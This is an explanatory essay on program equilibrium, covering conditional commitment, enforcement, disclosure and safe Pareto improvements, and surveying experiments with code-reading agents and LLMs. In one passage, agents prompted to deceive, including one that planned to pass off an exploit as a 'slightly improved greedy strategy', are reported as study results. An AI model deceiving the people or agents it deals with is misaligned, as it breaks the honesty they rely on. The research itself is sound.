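Cooperation between programs is consistent with Nash's definition. As Tennenholtz points out, a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. That game has many more strategies than the base game, where a player can only cooperate or defect. So one can argue that nothing has beaten Nash equilibrium, and that programs exceed only what the concept predicts for the base game.

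Ken Binmore, the game theorist who suggested studying players who can inspect each other, has long defended the prediction that rational players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore 2007) argues that they defect because the game lacks everything that would make cooperation rational. Binmore likens trying to explain their defection away to being puzzled that a good swimmer sinks with concrete around both feet. *Why all the fuss?* (Binmore 2015) still calls attempts to refute the standard analysis fallacious.

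Many of those attempts assume that people can make inner commitments that others can see. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) doubts that such mechanisms exist or that evolution would preserve them. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) calls the idea the Transparent Disposition Fallacy and observes that newspapers are full of examples of successful deceit. Slightly more than half of laboratory subjects cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's Dilemma. But in public goods experiments, which are similar dilemmas for groups, about 90 percent of subjects contribute nothing once they have experience.

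This evidence is about people, who can't hand each other their source code. Binmore accepts commitments with an outside enforcer, such as legal contracts, and a referee who runs the submitted programs is also an outside enforcer. A prisoner who picks an action directly should therefore defect, while a player who submits a program and expects to face the identical-copy program should submit a copy of it.

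Someone might still object that two identical programs are one player, so they aren't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Howard replies that the programs could differ in everything except the routine they use for this game. One could even write two different programs, each of which recognizes the other but not a copy of itself.

The payoffs haven't changed either, as they would if the players were close relatives who each cared about the pair's total. Each player's payoff would then be 6 if both cooperated, 5 if only one did, and 2 if neither did, so cooperating would be dominant and there would be no dilemma. Players who submit programs care only about their own payoffs, and each would still do best as the lone defector.

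A correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of a larger game, in which players receive private signals and choose how to respond to them. If enlarging the game disqualified a result, it would disqualify the correlated equilibrium payoff of 5.25 in Chicken too.

### What the base game leaves out

The table for the Prisoner's Dilemma lists actions and payoffs but omits whether the players can observe how each other decides, which affects what they should do. LaVictoire and colleagues argue that real agents normally have some information about how others decide. They treat full access to source code as a limiting case, which would be unusual even among artificial agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public.

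Adding to a game proves little if the additions force the players to cooperate. An enlarged game that simply removed the option to defect would solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but nobody would be impressed. Kalai and colleagues therefore require commitment to be voluntary, and they define the word precisely. For every action in the base game, each player must have a neutral device with two properties:

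- it takes that action whatever device the other player chooses;
- the other player's devices can't respond to which action it takes.

The divorcing couple example meets both conditions. Either spouse can skip the lawyers and be cooperative or aggressive in person, and no lawyer's behavior depends on which of these an unrepresented opposing spouse chooses.

Tennenholtz's program game, taken literally, meets only the first condition. A constant program always takes the same action, but the other program can read which action that is. A referee could fix this by accepting a sealed action in place of a program, so that the other programs could read only that the player had opted out. This matters when a player needs to be unpredictable. In Fortnow's version of rock-paper-scissors, where programs can't randomize, anyone who breaks an agreement is certain to lose, but a sealed random move would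 do as well on average as a tie.

A player can opt out, but can't restore the base game alone. In Chicken, a driver who refuses an agreement to swerve faces a program that goes straight, and can get at most 2. That driver might have been getting 7 before anyone had programs. The drivers return to the base game, with all its Nash equilibria, only if both opt out.

### What does the enforcing

Players have other ways to sustain cooperation, and each relies on a different threat.

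| Arrangement | What a lone defector faces | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeated play** | Defection in later rounds | The other player |
| **Binding contract** | A legal penalty | A court |
| **Mediator who can act** | Defection in the same round | The mediator |
| **Programs** | Defection in the same round | The other player's program |

In repeated play the players do the enforcing themselves, but they need a future to lose. Suppose that another round follows each round with probability d, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. A player who cooperates gets 3 per round. One who defects gets 5 once and 1 from then on, which is worth 5(1 − d) + d per round. Cooperation is therefore stable only if

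3 ≥ 5 − 4d,

which means that d must be at least 1/2. If the reward for defecting alone were 500, d would have to be about 0.996. And if both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round.

A contract can work by changing the payoffs. If defecting carries a fine of more than 2, a player facing a cooperator does better by cooperating too. A court has to find out what the players did and be able to collect the fine.

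The mediator in a correlated equilibrium only makes recommendations. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a stronger mediator, which can act for players who choose to hand over their move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this mediator cooperates for both players if both hand over their moves. If only one does, it defects for that player. Handing over the move has the same payoffs as submitting the identical-copy program. LaVictoire and colleagues credit Monderer and Tennenholtz with a way to keep cooperation among many players safe from groups who defect together, a problem that Tennenholtz's original construction leaves open.

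Tennenholtz says that one may also view the computer in a program game as a mediator. But the players don't have to entrust it with a plan, because their programs examine one another and determine each player's action.

### What has to be true of the programs

The programs can replace courts and mediators only if the code that a player shows is the code that runs. Otherwise, a player could display the identical-copy program, run "always defect" and get 5. If both players did this, both would defect, and the displayed code would be no better than a promise. The output must also be binding. Tennenholtz assumes that someone carries out the chosen actions, and notes that it needn't be the computer that runs the programs.

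Imperfect verification can deter defection if the temptation is small. Submitting a false program, like planning to defect when the plan may leak out, is worthwhile only if it is more likely than not to escape detection. But if the reward for defecting alone were 500, a false program would be worthwhile whenever its chance of escaping detection was above 0.4 percent. Only verification that never fails deters defection regardless of the size of the temptation.

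The other side must also be able to read the code. If no other player can see a player's instructions to a delegate, changing those instructions can't change what the others do. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1985 argument by Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro that unobserved delegation therefore can't really change a game's equilibrium. But in 1993, Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai found that even unobserved delegation may drastically affect payoffs if one considers only perfect equilibria, which exclude empty threats.

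Every program also has to halt, or there may be no payoffs to compare. Tennenholtz ensures this by banning loops, and Howard by imposing a time limit.

A time limit gives fast programs an advantage. If a fast program can simulate a slow one before time runs out, it can copy the slow program's move. The slow program then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so its author should make it cooperate, even though defecting is dominant in the base game. Howard also considers a looser rule, that programs only have to stop eventually. For every program there is then another that runs long enough to predict it, so no program can predict all the others.

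Finally, players need to know one another's payoffs to choose a threat that works. Defection punishes a player who gets 1 from mutual defection and 3 from mutual cooperation. But if that player secretly gets 4 from mutual defection, threatening to defect encourages them to defect.

### When players know different things

Private information can cause losses even when the players want the same thing. Kalai and colleagues describe a treasure that is equally likely to be in any of three places. Player 1 lives at the first place and player 2 at the second, and each knows whether the treasure is at their own place. Nobody lives at the third. Digging takes both players, and they must choose simultaneously where to go, without talking.

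Their best plan is for each player to stay home if the treasure is there and otherwise go to the other's home. They then meet at the treasure if it is in either home, but if it is in the third place they swap homes and miss it. The plan succeeds with probability 2/3, and no plan does better, because neither player can reach the treasure more often than that. Each player knows where it is when it is in their own home, which happens a third of the time, and otherwise has to pick between two equally likely places.

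Conditional devices raise the probability to 1. Each player chooses between a stubborn device, which stays home, and a flexible one, which goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn and to the third place if both are flexible. A player chooses the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at home. The choice of device therefore conveys whether the treasure is at that player's home, just as a conversation would.

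Neither player has a reason to mislead the other about the treasure. When interests conflict, a player may gain by misrepresenting what they know. Françoise Forges deals with this case in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), where players make conditional commitments after learning their private information. Forges proves that the equilibrium payoffs are the feasible payoffs that are incentive compatible and individually rational for each player given what that player knows. Incentive compatible means that no player would do better by acting as if their private information were different.

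The second condition rules out many good agreements. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, remove it by letting devices verifiably reveal their owners' private information and make this disclosure depend on the recipient's device.

They illustrate the problem with two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and the countries fight if country 2 rejects it. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10. Country 2 is equally likely to be strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 20 percent chance, and only country 2 knows which. War is then worth 70 to a strong country 2 and 10 to a weak one.

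An offer of 70 would always keep the peace but leave country 1 with only 30. If country 1 offers 10 instead, it keeps 90 when country 2 is weak, and when country 2 is strong they fight a war that is worth 10 to country 1, for an average of 50. Country 1 therefore offers 10, and they fight half the time.

A strong country 2 could invite inspectors to confirm its strength. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defenses, which country 1 could then attack by surprise. If the attack lowers country 2's payoff by another 30, proving its strength leaves it with 40, so it prefers to keep the weak point secret and fight, which gives it 70.

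Conditional disclosure solves this. Country 2's device admits inspectors only if country 1's device will refrain from attacking and will give country 2 a share of 75 if it is strong or 15 if it is weak. Both types of country 2 get 5 more than before, and country 1's average rises from 50 to 55. The agreement isn't incentive compatible, since a weak country 2 would claim to be strong if its word were enough, but it still works because the inspectors would discover the lie.

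DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can reach every feasible payoff that is individually rational given what each player knows. If one player deviates, the others coordinate the punishment by sharing their information with each other but not with the deviator. In an earlier model by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, devices disclosed their information unconditionally. They could sustain fewer outcomes because a deviator could exploit what it learned.

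### Agreeing on an equilibrium

Even when all these conditions hold, the players have to choose compatible programs. In Chicken, one driver might submit a program that cooperates with its copies on a plan for both to swerve. The other might submit a similar program with a plan in which only the first driver swerves. The texts don't match, so both programs carry out their threat to go straight. The drivers crash and get 0 each, even though both were willing to make an agreement.

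Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an office with a large supply of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the two would probably pick the same contract if they could talk first. Repeated games also have many equilibria, and Binmore's theory is that human fairness norms evolved to select among them. Neither solution helps programs coordinate if their authors never talk and share no such norm.

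*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies what happens when players may have mistaken beliefs about each other's programs. In the paper's example, two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| Slot that both assistants choose | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff |
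|---|---|---|
| **Slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
| **No shared slot** | 0 | 0 |

Each person might expect the other's program to demand its owner's favorite slot, but to accept the other slot when it faces a program that never accepts any slot but its owner's favorite. The best reply is then a program of that second kind. If both people reason this way, one program demands slot 1, the other demands slot 2, and the two people don't meet.

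A renegotiating program contains a default program. When it meets another renegotiating program, it computes what the two defaults would do. If the result is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, they play that instead. Otherwise, they play their defaults. Here both might replace a failed meeting with slot 3, which gives each person 1 instead of 0. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement" for changes like this, which leave every player at least as well off whatever the defaults turn out to be.

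Renegotiation seems to leave the players with a similar problem, since they could also disagree about which improvement to make. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore have each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, both programs use the same rule to pick an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome in the overlap is better for both players.

Suppose the first person's program accepts slot 1 and every outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either person. If the other program does the same with slot 2, the best outcome in the overlap is slot 3. If the other program also accepts slot 1, the rule picks slot 1. The first person has gained a fallback without giving up the chance of slot 3. In other cases, the rule could pick an added fallback over something better, so each program can also make the set of outcomes it accepts depend on the other's set.

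The main theorem concerns each player's lowest payoff among efficient outcomes, which are those with no Pareto improvement. If a program might leave a player with less than this payoff, the player has an alternative that is at least as good in expectation, and if all players switch to these alternatives, each is guaranteed at least this payoff. The guaranteed payoff is 1 in the scheduling game. In Chicken it is 2, so two drivers whose defaults would crash get at least 2 each if both switch. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0, because the outcome where one player cooperates alone is efficient and gives that player 0. This guarantee adds nothing there, since mutual defection already gives each player 1.

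The theorem requires players to be certain of two things, though they don't have to predict each other's programs correctly. First, programs that don't renegotiate must treat a renegotiating program exactly as they would treat its default. Second, if a player adds the fallback outcomes to their set, the other program may accept some of them but must not withdraw anything it would have accepted before. The theorem also assumes that players accept more outcomes when doing so doesn't lower their expected payoff, and that adding outcomes both players like at least as much as the current one never makes the shared rule produce a worse result for either.

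DiGiovanni and colleagues defend the second belief by pointing out that the fallback gives the other person no reason to bargain harder. A more generous offer would give them a reason, because if the first person's program also accepted slot 2, the other person could gain by refusing slot 1. This is why the guarantee is no higher than the worst efficient payoff.

The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation is harder to defend in Chicken. A driver could submit a program that goes straight against any opponent willing to settle for 2 and swerves against one that never settles. Against that program, a driver who renegotiates gets at most 2, while one who always goes straight gets 7. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such punishment implausible when the renegotiating program would otherwise behave just like its default, but they leave open which realistic beliefs would violate their assumptions.

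## Have agents that exchange programs exceeded the benchmarks in experiments?

The theorems describe what programs can sustain, and leave open whether anyone will write such programs. An experiment would have to pass three tests to show that agents have done so:

- **Payoff test:** the players earn more than in the best correlated equilibrium of the same game played without access to code.
- **Code test:** they earn it because their programs respond to one another's code, so that hiding the code would lower their payoffs.
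- **Deviation test:** no player could do better by submitting a different program.

Many of the experiments repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma for a fixed number of rounds. The benchmark is still a payoff of 1 per round, with or without a mediator, because players defect in the last round and therefore, by backward induction, in every earlier round.

### Language models that write programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* first tests whether language models understand strategic code. A model reads one of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then run the program to check the prediction. They removed comments and scrambled names so that a model couldn't recognize a strategy such as tit-for-tat by its label. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88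 percent of the time when only the class names were hidden and 84 percent when nearly all names were scrambled. Newer models would presumably do better. The test didn't cover the harder task of predicting how a program will respond to another program's text.

In the main experiment, pairs of agents built on the open-weight model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs for two games. One was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. Each program received its current opponent's text. The agents played ten matches. After each match, they saw the old programs and the results and wrote new programs.

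Some agents were instructed only to maximize their score, some to maximize it cooperatively, and some to deceive where it helped. All three kinds scored best against the cooperative agents. The deceptive agents moderately exploited the cooperative agents, but did not do much better than their opponents overall.

The results of the code test were unfavorable. The researchers traced how each program used its opponent's text and found that this use peaked in the first match and then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents dropped the code-reading parts and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which respond only to past moves.

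The agents themselves did keep reading old programs between matches, but this is different from making a commitment that depends on the rival's current program. In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent noticed that its rival's last program chose coins by a fixed rule. It wrote a program that uses this rule to predict the rival's next move, and planned to pass it off as a slightly improved greedy strategy. This was a good reply to the old program, but the new program never uses the rival's current text, which it receives. If the rival had switched programs, the agent's program would not have responded to the new text.

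In a smaller experiment, researchers told another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Over ten 20-round games, the programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves. They therefore averaged between about 2.7 and 2.9 points per round, depending on how often both defected in the same round, which is far above the benchmark of 1. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. But tit-for-tat would do much the same, and the instructions suggested it as a fallback and cooperation as an opening move. The experiment had no comparison group whose programs couldn't see each other's code, so it's unclear how much seeing the code mattered.

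The paper's evidence for "approximate program equilibria" comes from replicator dynamics, a model of a population in which a type of agent becomes more common when it earns more than the average. Each type was given one of the three sets of instructions. In the Coin Game, the agents told only to maximize their score took over the population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

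This is a weak deviation test because it compares only three kinds of agents, not all the programs a player could submit. Two programs that play tit-for-tat for ten rounds get 30 points each. A program that cooperates nine times and then defects gets 32 against tit-for-tat. If no agent in the population writes that program, we can't learn from the dynamics that it would do better.

### High payoffs without any code

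Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, obtained cooperation from agents that had no code to read. They ran Google's Gemini Pro in separate sessions, one for each player. In one game, two firms choose quantities x₁ and x₂, and the first earns

x₁ × (15 − x₁ − x₂).

A firm's best reply to a quantity x is (15 − x)/2, so in the only Nash equilibrium each firm produces 5 and earns 25. Repeatedly deleting dominated quantities also leaves only 5, so this is the only correlated equilibrium too. The firms' combined profit is highest when each produces 3.75 and earns 28.125.

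The agents began with an output of 5. One cut to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75. When the researchers made an agent's rival raise its output to 5.625, the agent retaliated by producing 5, then returned to 3.75 once the rival had cut back. In the last round, with no future cooperation to protect, the agent played its best reply.

These payoffs beat the single-round benchmark, but a ten-round plan can also beat it in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Suppose both firms plan to produce 3.75 units for nine rounds and 5 in the tenth, and to flood the market with 15 if the other departs from the plan. A firm that cheats in round nine earns about 31.6 instead of 28.1, but then gets nothing in round ten instead of 25. Neither firm gains by deviating, and each averages about 27.8 per round. The threat is empty because carrying it out would also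 reduce the profit of the firm that made it, but Nash equilibrium doesn't exclude empty threats. The ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, because mutual defection already holds both players to their minimax value, so neither can threaten anything worse.

The prompts also affected the results. Agents instructed to maximize only their current-round profit converged to the Nash equilibrium. In the second game, agents bid for shares of a resource, and cutting both bids from 0.5 to 0.1 raised each agent's profit from 0.5 to 0.9. The agents' prompt in this game included an explanation that lower bids would help everyone, and instructions to match low bids and punish high ones.

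Payoffs above the one-shot Nash level can come from repetition or instructions. The program-writing agents also played repeatedly, saw past moves and in some cases had instructions to cooperate, so their payoffs alone can't show that they reached a program equilibrium.

### Tournaments with visible source code

Entrants in a 2013 contest on the discussion site LessWrong submitted programs to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so repetition could not explain any cooperation. Each program could read and run its opponent's code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, gave a sample entry that cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with a program that always cooperates.

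*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Alex Mennen, 2013) lists the scores of the 21 programs entered. They averaged about 29 points, more than the 20 each would have scored if all had defected in every match. But the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, and the winner, which scored 39 points, was biased toward defecting.

Many of the extra points came from programs that cooperated when they had no reason to. Three identical entries cooperated with everyone. The program that came last based its moves on its opponent's code, but it cooperated with a program that defected in every match. It did so because that program's text contained the word "quine", which means a program that prints its own text. Mistakes like these can push average payoffs above the benchmark, but the resulting outcomes fail the deviation test because the players who made the mistakes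 would have done better by defecting.

Luck also affected the ranking, as the three identical entries scored 24, 26 and 28. When a commenter reran the contest 100 times, two programs that had mostly defected finished ahead of the original winner. The new leader, by an entrant called Quinn, had cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators. A program like this would also exploit the announcement's sample entry by cooperating in the simulation and defecting in the real match.

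*Followup to: Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament* describes a contest in which eleven programs played 100-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma and could simulate one another before each move. In 963 of 1,000 elimination tournaments, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with one another throughout, so each earned 300 points per match instead of the 100 from mutual defection. They used simulation to check whether an opponent would punish defection, and cooperated if it would.

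Access to code can make cooperation stable in the last round here, which memory can't do. One commenter described a program that defects forever after any defection. In round 98, it also simulates its opponent's moves in rounds 99 and 100, and starts defecting immediately if it foresees a defection. An opponent that defects in round 98 or earlier gains 2 points and then loses at least 4. An opponent that plans to defect later faces defection in the last three rounds, and gets at most 3 points from them instead of 9. Two copies of the program cooperate for all 100 rounds, and neither player can gain by switching to a program that defects.

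The contest's scores don't show that most of the cooperation came from code-reading. A variant of tit-for-tat that didn't simulate other programs had the second-highest average score in the first stage. The entrant who wrote one of the joint winning programs thought plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well.

Elimination contests also give players a reason to lower a rival's score. A program called TatForTit won 32 tournaments by defecting in the second-to-last round against a finalist that was still cooperating. If both then defect in the last round, TatForTit scores 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of mutual cooperation, but its rival's total falls from 6 to 1. That helps TatForTit in an elimination contest, but it would be pointless for a player who cared only about its own score.

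### Changing only what programs know

Duclaux and colleagues changed access to code while holding everything else fixed, which none of these experiments did. They simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each player 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Players choose among eight programs. Two are constant, two are the length-limited FairBot and its mirror image, and four simulate their opponents against test programs.

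With full access to code, there are equilibria in which the players always cooperate, equilibria in which they always defect, and one in which both cooperate with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use FairBot at least one-ninth of the time. FairBot protects more trusting programs from defectors, but only if enough players use it. If two-thirds of a population always cooperates and the rest are FairBots, a defector averages 3 × 2/3 = 2, the same as everyone else. With a larger share of unconditional cooperators, a defector would do better than everyone else.

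They also ran replicator dynamics from 1,000 random starting populations, all of which reached full cooperation. The same happened with libraries of seven and twelve programs, and in 97.5 percent of runs with a library of ten. A few matchups depend on the open problem about the length of consistency proofs. When they assumed the opposite answer, 95.9 percent of the eight-program populations still reached full cooperation.

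They then gave the programs less information. Under partial transparency, a program receives a belief instead of its opponent's text. The belief is a probability distribution over the eight programs that gives more weight to those resembling the real opponent. A program with caution level α cooperates if its belief assigns a total probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with.

The transparency level t is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes:

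t = 1 − (uncertainty that remains, in bits) / log₂ 8.

Uncertainty over eight equally likely programs is three bits, so at t = 0.48 the information removes 1.44 bits on average. The table gives the lowest t at which full cooperation is an equilibrium, for two measures of resemblance.

| Caution level α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Programs that act alike** | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
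| **Programs with similar code** | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as t rises. With a caution level of α = 0.8 and resemblance based on behavior, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at t = 0.47, but every simulated population cooperated fully at t = 0.48. More cautious programs need more information because a real cooperator has to look trustworthy enough to reach their threshold. At α = 1 any doubt prevents cooperation, so cooperation requires full transparency. When t was too low for full cooperation, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

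These simulations pass the payoff test and the code test, since cooperation appears when only the programs' information changes. They pass the deviation test only when players are limited to the eight programs. No program, even outside the eight, can exploit FairBot under full transparency. Under partial transparency, however, a ninth program that resembles a cooperator but defects might destroy the equilibrium. Every program in a run also has the same caution level, which players can't choose. The finding of a single threshold at each caution level depends on the answer assumed for the unresolved proof-length question. Under the opposite answer, cooperation can appear at low transparency, disappear and then return as transparency rises.

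### Numbers in place of source code

Written programs are hard to improve in small steps. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace them with adjustable numbers, or parameters, as in a neural network. In their simplest model, each player i chooses a number θᵢ between −5 and 5, and cooperates with probability

pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The coupling γ determines how strongly each player responds to the other's number. At γ = 0 nobody responds, as in ordinary play.

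Suppose both numbers are 0, so each player cooperates half the time. A small increase in θ₁ raises player 1's own probability of cooperating at a rate of 1/4 and player 2's at a rate of γ/4. With the usual payoffs, player 1 loses 1.5 per unit of its own cooperation and gains 3.5 per unit of player 2's. The overall effect on player 1's payoff is

(−1.5 + 3.5γ) / 4,

which is positive when γ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Todorov and colleagues prove the general version of this threshold. In their simulations, selfish players who repeatedly took small steps toward a higher payoff moved toward defection below it and toward cooperation above it.

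A player who cannot gain from a small change in θ may still gain from a large one. At γ = 0.7, learning favors cooperation near the starting point, but mutual cooperation at θ = 5 is not an equilibrium. A player who switched to about −4.7 would raise their payoff from 3 to nearly 4, because they would cooperate only 23 percent of the time while the other player still cooperated about 85 percent of the time. At γ = 1.5, the researchers checked the whole range from −5 to 5 and found no profitable deviation.

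However, that result depends on players not having the option to defect. If the other player chooses 5, a player who chooses −5 still cooperates with probability σ(−5 + 7.5), or 92 percent. The other player's probability of cooperating falls to 8 percent, so the player who tried to defect averages only about 0.3. Kalai and colleagues exclude this kind of game because they require commitment to be voluntary, which means a player must be able to choose any action of the base game regardless of what the other does.

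In another version, a small neural network helps determine each player's response, and the players also learn how strongly to respond to each other. Players that began with a coupling of 1.5 reached cooperation, but those that began with no response to the other player did not reliably find it, even though their networks could represent cooperation. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* cites a similar 2020 result by Hutter, in which reinforcement-learning agents could see each other's policies but still failed to converge to cooperative equilibria.
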